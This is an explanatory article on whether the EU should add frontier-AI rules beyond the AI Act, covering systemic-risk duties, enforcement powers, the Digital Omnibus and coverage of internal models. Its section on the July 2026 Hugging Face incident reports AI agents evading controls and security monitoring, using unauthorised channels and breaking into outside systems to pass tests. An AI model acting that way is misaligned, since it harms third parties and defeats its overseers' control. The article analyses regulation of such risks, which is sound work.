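# Whether the EU should regulate frontier AI beyond the AI Act: further rules, national choice and market choice

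## What EU law already requires of frontier AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places duties on companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026. People disagree about whether the duties are sufficient. Some want the Union to impose further binding obligations on frontier developers, while others would leave any further choice to national governments, or to developers and their customers. All of them base their arguments on the current law, but some claims made about it are wrong.

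The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a working application, such as a program that sorts job applications. The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and below these a class of "high-risk" uses that includes CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. A general-purpose AI model underlies such applications. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, covers a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. The rules for these models are in a separate chapter, Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56). "Frontier model" is a policy term, not one of the Act's categories.

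The duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act covers providers anywhere in the world, so a Californian company that offers its model to Europeans has the same duties as a French one (Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union in the course of business. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this can be through downloads, cloud services or a programming interface (API). The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, so models that a company uses only internally are a difficult case.

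### How a model enters the stricter tier

Chapter V sets some duties for every general-purpose model and more for models "with systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale to everything that other companies build on the model. The market impact can come from the number of users the models reach or from foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

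A model can enter the stricter tier in two ways, according to the European Commission's copy of *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Either technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

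Capabilities are hard to measure and easy to argue about, so the legislators added a presumption based on computing power. The law presumes high impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for a model's training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications of numbers. Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training data can estimate on which side of the line it falls. The usual rule of thumb is

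C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The factor 6 comes from the mechanics of training. Passing one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about four. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens this gives

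6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

or 3.6 times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, would come to 6.3 × 10^24 and stay below it. With 15 trillion tokens the line falls at about 111 billion parameters.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but many recent models activate only part of the network at a time, and for these N should include only the active parameters. It also covers only the main training run, while Article 51 counts cumulative computation, so later rounds of training add to the total.

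Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to report long before the run ends. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes how a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, because of its particular characteristics, presents no systemic risk.

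Computation is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Article 51 therefore directs the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which lets it change limited parts of a law under powers granted by that law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can use this power to change which models fall into the stricter tier, but not the obligations that apply to them.

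### The duties

Four duties bind every provider of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's copy of *Article 53* sets them out:

- The provider keeps technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hands it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- It gives companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
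- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting the notices by which rightholders keep their works out of data mining.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The duties in Article 53 mainly concern disclosure, and none of them requires a provider to make its model safer.

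*Article 55*, as reproduced by the compliance company Holistic AI, applies only to the stricter tier. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. This last duty matters because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards.

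The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breach of rules protecting fundamental rights. In Osborne Clarke's text, the definition covers incidents and malfunctions of an AI *system*, which does not quite fit a duty on the providers of models.

Article 55 leaves much open. It requires cybersecurity to be "adequate" and testing to reflect the state of the art, which may change from year to year. It sets no level of risk at which a provider must stop, and it does not require an authority to approve a model before release.

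### The Code of Practice

The legislators left the detail to a voluntary document. Under Article 56, the AI Office can invite providers and national authorities to draw up codes of practice, with support from independent experts, downstream companies and civil society. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 10 July 2025 as the publication date of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two spell out the duties in Article 53, and the third applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to the third chapter undertake to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and report to the AI Office on each model they release. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over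 the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A provider has the same duties whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it proves that it complies. A signatory may point to the Code as evidence that it fulfils Articles 53 and 55. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses case by case. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Most of the relevant providers have signed.

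The Code is still weaker than a harmonised standard, a technical norm from the European standards bodies. A provider that follows such a standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, so the authority has to show why it falls short. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that a code of practice has "limited legal effect" and grants no such presumption. This regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It can still lay down common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, as the text in Holistic AI's *Article 56* shows. Those rules would bind everyone, and adopting them would require a committee procedure with the member states but no new legislation.

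### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches during the first year. According to the European Commission, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 come under the Act only from 2 August 2027. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities have no enforcement powers of their own over them.

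According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it uses its formal powers only when dialogue does not suffice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies three such powers, which escalate in sequence and are each backed by fines.

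The sequence starts with a request for information. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and indicate the fines for misleading answers. A company that builds on a general-purpose model can give the Commission reason to make a request by lodging a complaint against the model's provider, through a channel the Commission announced in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

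If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board, which is made up of member state representatives. *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a model in the stricter tier to investigate systemic risks, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code.

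The Commission can then require measures. *Article 93* lets it request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 obliges providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it). It can also request measures to reduce a risk where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the power to request compliance leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties, so the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can obtain a specific safety measure. A provider can avoid such a demand by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

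The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The only condition in Article 93 is the general one that the measure be necessary and appropriate. For a company that earns money in Europe, these measures may well be a more serious threat than a fine.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 1.2 billion. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act's substantive duties, or for refusing to give information, open the model for evaluation or carry out a requested measure. The provider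 has a right to be heard before the decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The 7% ceiling on fines, with EUR 35 million as the alternative amount, applies to the practices that the Act bans outright, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Some press reports, including PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*, mistakenly give 7% as the ceiling for frontier models.

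### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and how the Union makes a law

Much of the confusion about the current law comes from the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500 observes that people widely describe it as a postponement, which is accurate for high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready in time.

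The duties for general-purpose models did not change. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, in which Chapter V still applies from 2 August 2025, and Holistic AI notes that Article 55 has not changed since its adoption. Some amendments point towards more supervision. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office also gained inspection powers and, with some exceptions, exclusive supervision over systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model will therefore normally deal with the AI Office for both.

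The Commission first proposes an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each decide what they want to change, and their negotiators then work out a compromise. The text becomes law only if both institutions approve it. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population.

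The AI Act took about three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to europeansources.info, the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, they reached an informal agreement that December, and the final approvals came in March and May 2024. The Omnibus passed much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation is dated 8 July. The legislators had a deadline, because without the amendment the high-risk rules would have begun to apply on 2 August. A new duty for frontier developers would have to go through Parliament and the Council in the same way.

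## What counts as a further rule, and who wants one

A further rule is a binding duty on frontier developers that the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, does not already contain. Requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would be a further rule, and it would need an amendment that both Parliament and the Council accept. Fining a company for breaching the Act would not count, because the Commission already has that power. European politicians who call for action on frontier AI ask for quite different things, and much of the dispute over "more regulation" is about measures that are not further rules.

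### Six measures and their reach

The times below are rough estimates from past cases.

| Measure | Who decides | Time needed | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing present duties | The Commission, through the AI Office | Weeks for a request for information, perhaps two years for a fine | The conduct of a provider that falls short of the law |
| Reinterpreting duties by guidelines or a revised Code of Practice | The Commission for guidelines; the AI Office with experts and providers for the Code | Three months to a year | What counts as compliance |
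| Changing thresholds by delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Six months to a year | Which models fall into the stricter tier |
| Using other laws in force | The authority that each law names | Months to bring a service under the law, then as for enforcement | Risks that the other law covers |
| Amending the AI Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months at best | Any duty or power in the Act |
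| Passing a new law | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | A year and a half to more than three years | Anything the EU treaties allow |

The Commission has not yet finished a case against a provider of a general-purpose model, so the figure for fines comes from a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it EUR 120 million in December 2025.

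Guidelines are much quicker. The Commission consulted on its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models in April 2025 and published them that July, while the Code of Practice took about ten months. Neither can create a duty, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. But a new reading of the Act can still matter a great deal. According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 1 December 2026 that under the Act providers may not go on developing, marketing or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. Article 55 has no such sentence, and her wording closely follows an undertaking in the Code's voluntary chapter on safety. If the AI Office read the duty to "mitigate" risks as a duty to stop when mitigation fails, the effect would come close to a further rule, though a provider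 could ask the Court to reject that reading.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission can use a delegated act to loosen the rules or tighten them. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would remove the presumption for a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25, while lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would apply the presumption to a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24. Under a separate power, the Commission can update the annexes that list what a provider's technical documentation must contain, but it cannot use that power to add a safety duty.

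Other EU laws cover parts of the problem. The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union and that the Commission has designated. Every year they must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and pay for an independent audit, and the fine for a breach can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is now a designated service. But systemic risk has a different meaning in this law than in the AI Act. It includes illegal content and effects on elections, minors and public health, so the law suits a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice much better than an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that escapes from a test. The competition lawyer Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, notes that the Digital Services Act has little application to internal models that are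 not part of the regulated service. The duties in the Digital Services Act are absent from the AI Act, but they are already law, and applying them to a chatbot requires a designation, not new legislation.

EU cybersecurity law mostly binds the possible victims of an attack and their suppliers, and places few duties on the company that trained the AI model an attacker might use. The Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, requires makers of software and connected devices to build in security and repair flaws. The NIS2 Directive requires operators in 18 critical sectors, such as hospitals and power grids, to manage their cyber risks. Both laws make it harder for an attacker who uses AI to succeed.

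The Digital Omnibus is the only precedent for amendments. In March 2026, four months after the Commission's proposal, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to InfoCom's *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the final vote in June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law entered into force eight months after the proposal, but everyone faced a deadline and the text mainly postponed duties, so a contested new duty would probably take longer.

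A new law takes longer still. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and 63 months from proposal until the Commission could fine the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 to expand European computing capacity, and the target for agreement is the last quarter of 2027, about eighteen months later. techUK's *What the European Commission 2027 Work Programme means for UK tech* warns that such targets may move. Unlike the AI Act, the proposed act defines "frontier AI", though its purpose is to direct computing power and money to frontier projects.

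### Measures that put no duty on developers

The EU can also act on frontier risks without placing new requirements on developers. The clearest example is the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026), which responds to the worry that models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than people can repair them. Most of its remedies are public services, guidance and research funding.

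By 2027 the Commission wants to support a European centre that can evaluate AI models, including for cyber risks, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The centre would give developers a European choice of outside evaluator, and authorities would learn of new dangers from its findings, but it would not certify anything. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's research centre are to set up a secure platform by the end of 2026 where hospitals, grid operators and others can try out AI for cyber defence. Participants bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The Commission also plans a research competition for systems that help repair software flaws.

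The plan's "Blueprint" for access, due in the last quarter of 2026, is meant to explain how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Some companies restrict such models to selected customers, and the European Commission complains that their criteria are often opaque. The plan states that the Blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers", although the Commission could have proposed a duty to grant access on fair terms.

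The line between a service and a duty is not always clear. Signatories of the Code of Practice must use adequately qualified outside evaluators and pass any available reports to the AI Office. The Commission will now propose criteria for those evaluators. Strict criteria would make the existing commitment more demanding without a vote by legislators.

### Who asks for what

The Commission's leaders describe the danger in strong terms and want to meet it with existing law and international cooperation. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier models in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. She said that models now in development would allow hacking on a scale nobody had expected, and she worried about models that help to build more capable successors.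 According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, she offered to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models and on early warning, and invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down. She set no date for that meeting. In the same speech she announced binding rules for social media, including a ban for children under 13 and a requirement that platforms prove they are safe, but she announced no new duty for frontier developers.

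Virkkunen has held much the same position for months. On 25 August she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU regards loss of human control over AI as one of the most serious security risks, and pointed to the AI Act as the safeguard (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). Reuters reported on 9 October that she called the EU "well equipped". On 1 December she promised to use the Commission's enforcement powers in full. The July action plan had made a similar but conditional claim that existing laws are robust to new threats "if implemented effectively".

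The Commission's plans for 2027 fit these statements. Its work programme of 4 November contains 23 new initiatives, down from 38 in 2026, and concentrates on applying existing law, as CursDeGuvernare's *Comisia Europeană* reports. A digital package due in the second quarter of 2027 will deal with simplification and copyright. The Standard's *EU Commission unveils 2027 work programme for a stronger, more sovereign Europe* lists a blueprint for using AI in five sectors among the main deliverables, but no new duty for frontier developers. The programme does not rule one out, and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the Commission could put forward other initiatives if needed, according to Ekonomist's *AB'nin 2027 öncelikleri rekabetçilik ve enerji fiyatları olacak*.

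Members of the European Parliament disagree about speed as much as law. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs Parliament's group monitoring AI, said in September that the EU had already legislated for the scenario of AI escaping control through the AI Act. 24 часа's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* quotes him alongside a Commission spokesman who made the same point. Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen* reports criticism from Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat from von der Leyen's own party who worked on the AI Act. He said after her speech that the Commission's entire way of working did not suit such rapid change and that enforcement was not where it should be. Those complaints are about how existing law is applied. Voss also wants rules on who pays when AI causes damage, and other members have proposed product-liability provisions to fill gaps in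 the AI Act. These proposals would require legislation. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

Parliament as a whole has come closest to addressing frontier AI in a resolution of 12 November, which passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Its main subject is the use of AI in democratic processes and public administration. It also calls for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding, and the vote is weak evidence of whether a majority would support a particular duty on developers.

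In November, three non-profit organisations that campaign for AI safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent the European Council an open letter asking mainly for enforcement rather than a new law (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of Parliament, argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026, when the newest models gained dangerous cyberattack skills and AI systems out of human control attacked European computer systems. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. They also ask for public capacity to check what developers declare, and for an international board. Their central demand is almost the same as what Virkkunen promised on 1 December, but they doubt it will happen unless heads of government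 insist.

National governments are further apart. Hungary has gone furthest. Its October discussion paper proposes a team of EU experts who could enter a company's development and testing and slow or stop the work if they found a model too risky, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). That power would be a further rule. The Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argues that voluntary commitments by developers are not enough. Finland and Estonia asked for less. Their letter before the November summit called for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents and an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Both could exist without new duties on developers. When ministers met on 1 December, France and Estonia supported international cooperation on safety,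 while Germany's minister stressed that Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

Other leaders have wanted less regulation or a delay. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called in June 2025 for a pause in central parts of the AI rules, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz in April 2026 sought an exemption for industrial uses, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ προετοιμάζει συζήτηση κορυφής για την ασφάλεια και την AI* (2026). Neither request was specific to frontier models. In November, 59 European founders and scientists asked for a large AI budget and binding cuts to red tape, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

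The European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government, has not settled the matter. In its October conclusions, it called for progress on simplifying several bodies of law, including digital rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for faster reforms amid energy crisis and Ukraine war* (2026). The leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. Afterwards their president, António Costa, called clear oversight a condition for public trust and said that experience with the AI Act could help the EU shape international standards, InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports. They will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

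### Enforcement so far

The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers. In November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers whose models had been involved in safety incidents. In the best known incident, in July, agents running on OpenAI's technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

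These are sensible questions, but a request for information is the Commission's mildest formal tool. The November letter's plea for evaluations suggests that the Commission had not gone further, at least in public.

Staffing may be part of the reason. The New York Times reported in September that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people. Even if they did nothing but supervise the 30 or so companies, each company would get little more than one official. 24 часа reports that the office has therefore brought in outside researchers, including specialists from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI's researchers also called on METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This overlap shows how few organisations can do this work and how easily the regulator and the companies it supervises come to rely on the same one, though it does not show that METR's judgement is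 compromised.

### Enforce first, legislate later?

McNamara and the Commission roughly agree that the EU should use the law it has before writing more. There are good reasons for this. The powers are four months old, and nobody knows yet how much the AI Office can require under a phrase such as "adequate" cybersecurity. A careful legislator would want to see the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic before adding rules. If the main obstacle is a shortage of staff, a new duty would give the same officials more to do. Reopening the Act also invites amendments from governments that want to weaken it, as Merz tried to do during the Omnibus negotiations.

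The view holds where an existing duty already covers the risk. Suppose criminals use a model on sale in Europe to break into hospital networks. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate that risk, and the Commission can evaluate the model, require safeguards and ultimately take it off the market. A second law with the same requirements would add little until the Commission had tried enforcing the first.

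Stronger enforcement does not help where no duty applies. Huijts argues that the AI Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before release, so an incident in a controlled test may fall outside the framework. How far that gap extends is a difficult legal question. To the extent that he is right, a larger and bolder AI Office would not help, because the Commission cannot punish the breach of a duty that does not exist. Voss's complaint about liability also concerns a gap that enforcement cannot fill. However many fines the Commission imposes, the AI Act will not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged.

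Waiting also has a cost, since the technology changes in the meantime. The July action plan cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that the length of the cyber tasks the best models can complete without help has been doubling over months rather than years. If the doubling time is d months, the length grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every six months, a figure used here only for illustration, it would grow about 2.5-fold during an amendment as quick as the Omnibus, 8-fold during eighteen months of negotiation and 90-fold during the 39 months that the AI Act took. Longer tasks do not translate directly into greater harm, and the trend may not last. But if legislators start drafting only after enforcement reveals a gap, the total delay includes both the wait for enforcement to reveal it and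 the time needed to legislate.

EU law does not require that order. The Commission could draft a narrow amendment for risks the Act does not cover while the AI Office pursues those it does. The digital package planned for the second quarter of 2027 could include it, although the package's announced subjects are different. A proposal made then would become law around the start of 2028 if it moved as fast as the Omnibus, or in late 2028 if it took eighteen months.

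## Whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company

Huijts's claim that the AI Act generally leaves out internal models matters because developers often use their best models themselves before anyone else can, and never release some models at all. Researchers call this in-house use internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did. Staff may use such a model for legal work, for writing code or, more worryingly, for designing its successor. Legal writers disagree about whether the Act's safety duties apply to such use, and an incident in July 2026 made the question practical.

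### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got round the controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and entered both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, largely to look for ways to pass the tests. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

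OpenAI staff noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, and they did not stop the evaluation after a further warning on 27 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR investigated the events of 7 to 13 July with another research organisation, Redwood Research. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people.

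The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model of comparable scale. The legal difficulty comes from the difference between them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the research model as the main driver of the intrusion. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described that model as an internal prototype that the company had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

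If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the Union market at the time, OpenAI had duties under Article 55 for that model, including reporting serious incidents. The research model probably exceeded the 10^25 threshold, but it is unclear whether the Act applied to it at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have made the issue public. Timing would also complicate a fine, because the break-in happened shortly before the Commission could impose one.

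### Why the Act may not apply

The argument depends on the difference between *placing on the market*, the first supply in the Union in the course of business, and *putting into service*. A provider puts a system into service by supplying it for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union". A software company that sells a translation program places it on the market. A bank that writes its own program for scoring loan applications puts it into service when it starts using it in its Frankfurt branch, even though it doesn't sell the program.

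Under the Act, only systems can be put into service. Article 2(1)(a) therefore covers providers of AI systems if they place them on the market or put them into service, but covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place them on the market. In ordinary language, a model that a developer keeps to itself has not been placed on the market. On this reading, the developer has no duties under Article 55 for that model, however capable it is.

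The exclusions for research support the same reading. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

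The plain wording therefore supports Huijts's reading. The Next Web reaches the same conclusion about the July incident, reasoning that Article 55 applies once a model is placed on the market and that OpenAI never placed the research model on the market. This reading is also practical, because both the company and the AI Office can identify the date a model is placed on the market. Judges might well hesitate to uphold a heavy fine if the company could have discovered its duty only by combining several definitions and a recital.

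### Why it may apply after all

By contrast, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published by Lawfare, that the Act may cover models a company never releases. She considers the question especially important for AI systems that develop new versions of themselves, because much of that work happens inside the companies.

The best support for her view is in recital 97. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law.) The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the relevant passage, which makes four points:

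- If a provider builds its own model into its own system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
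- The definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models that a provider uses, before placing them on the market, solely for research, development and prototyping.

The rule about a provider's own system could bring in many internal models, because a model is of little use to a company's staff without an interface, tools and permissions, and adding these makes it part of a system. The European Commission similarly considers agents to be AI systems because they have some form of interface, and says they typically contain a general-purpose model. Pistillo concludes that a developer puts a system into service when it gives its staff an internal coding agent, and that the model inside that system then counts as placed on the market.

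The European Commission's official set of answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), combines the exception for purely internal processes with the sentence about systemic risk, so that a provider can rely on the exception only if its model does not have systemic risk. On this reading, a frontier developer could not use the exception by showing that its internal use was inessential. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give some further support. As Pistillo notes, their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes", although recital 97 implies that this cannot mean every internal process of every model.

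Pistillo also points to an odd result of the narrow reading. If the Act covers internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a company that uses a weaker, specialised model internally could come under the Act while one that uses a frontier model might not, even though the Act treats the most capable models as the most dangerous. Still, legislators may have meant to leave companies alone until they release something, and Pistillo himself cites the view that the duties for general-purpose models are a "light" version of those for systems.

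A different argument relies on duties that begin before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Signatories of the Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to assessing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continuing to develop, release or use a model only if they find those risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In her statement of 1 December on unacceptable risk, Virkkunen also applied the Act to the whole life cycle. But in October, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she had described the Act's purpose as keeping untested, dangerous systems off the market, a description that fits Huijts's reading better.

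A duty to test a commercial model during training does not establish a duty to test a model that will never be commercial, so the life-cycle argument proves less than it seems to. Pistillo warns against confusing what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers with whether the Act covers a model at all. Similarly, food law can require a bakery to keep its kitchen clean for the bread it sells without covering a loaf that the baker makes for the family.

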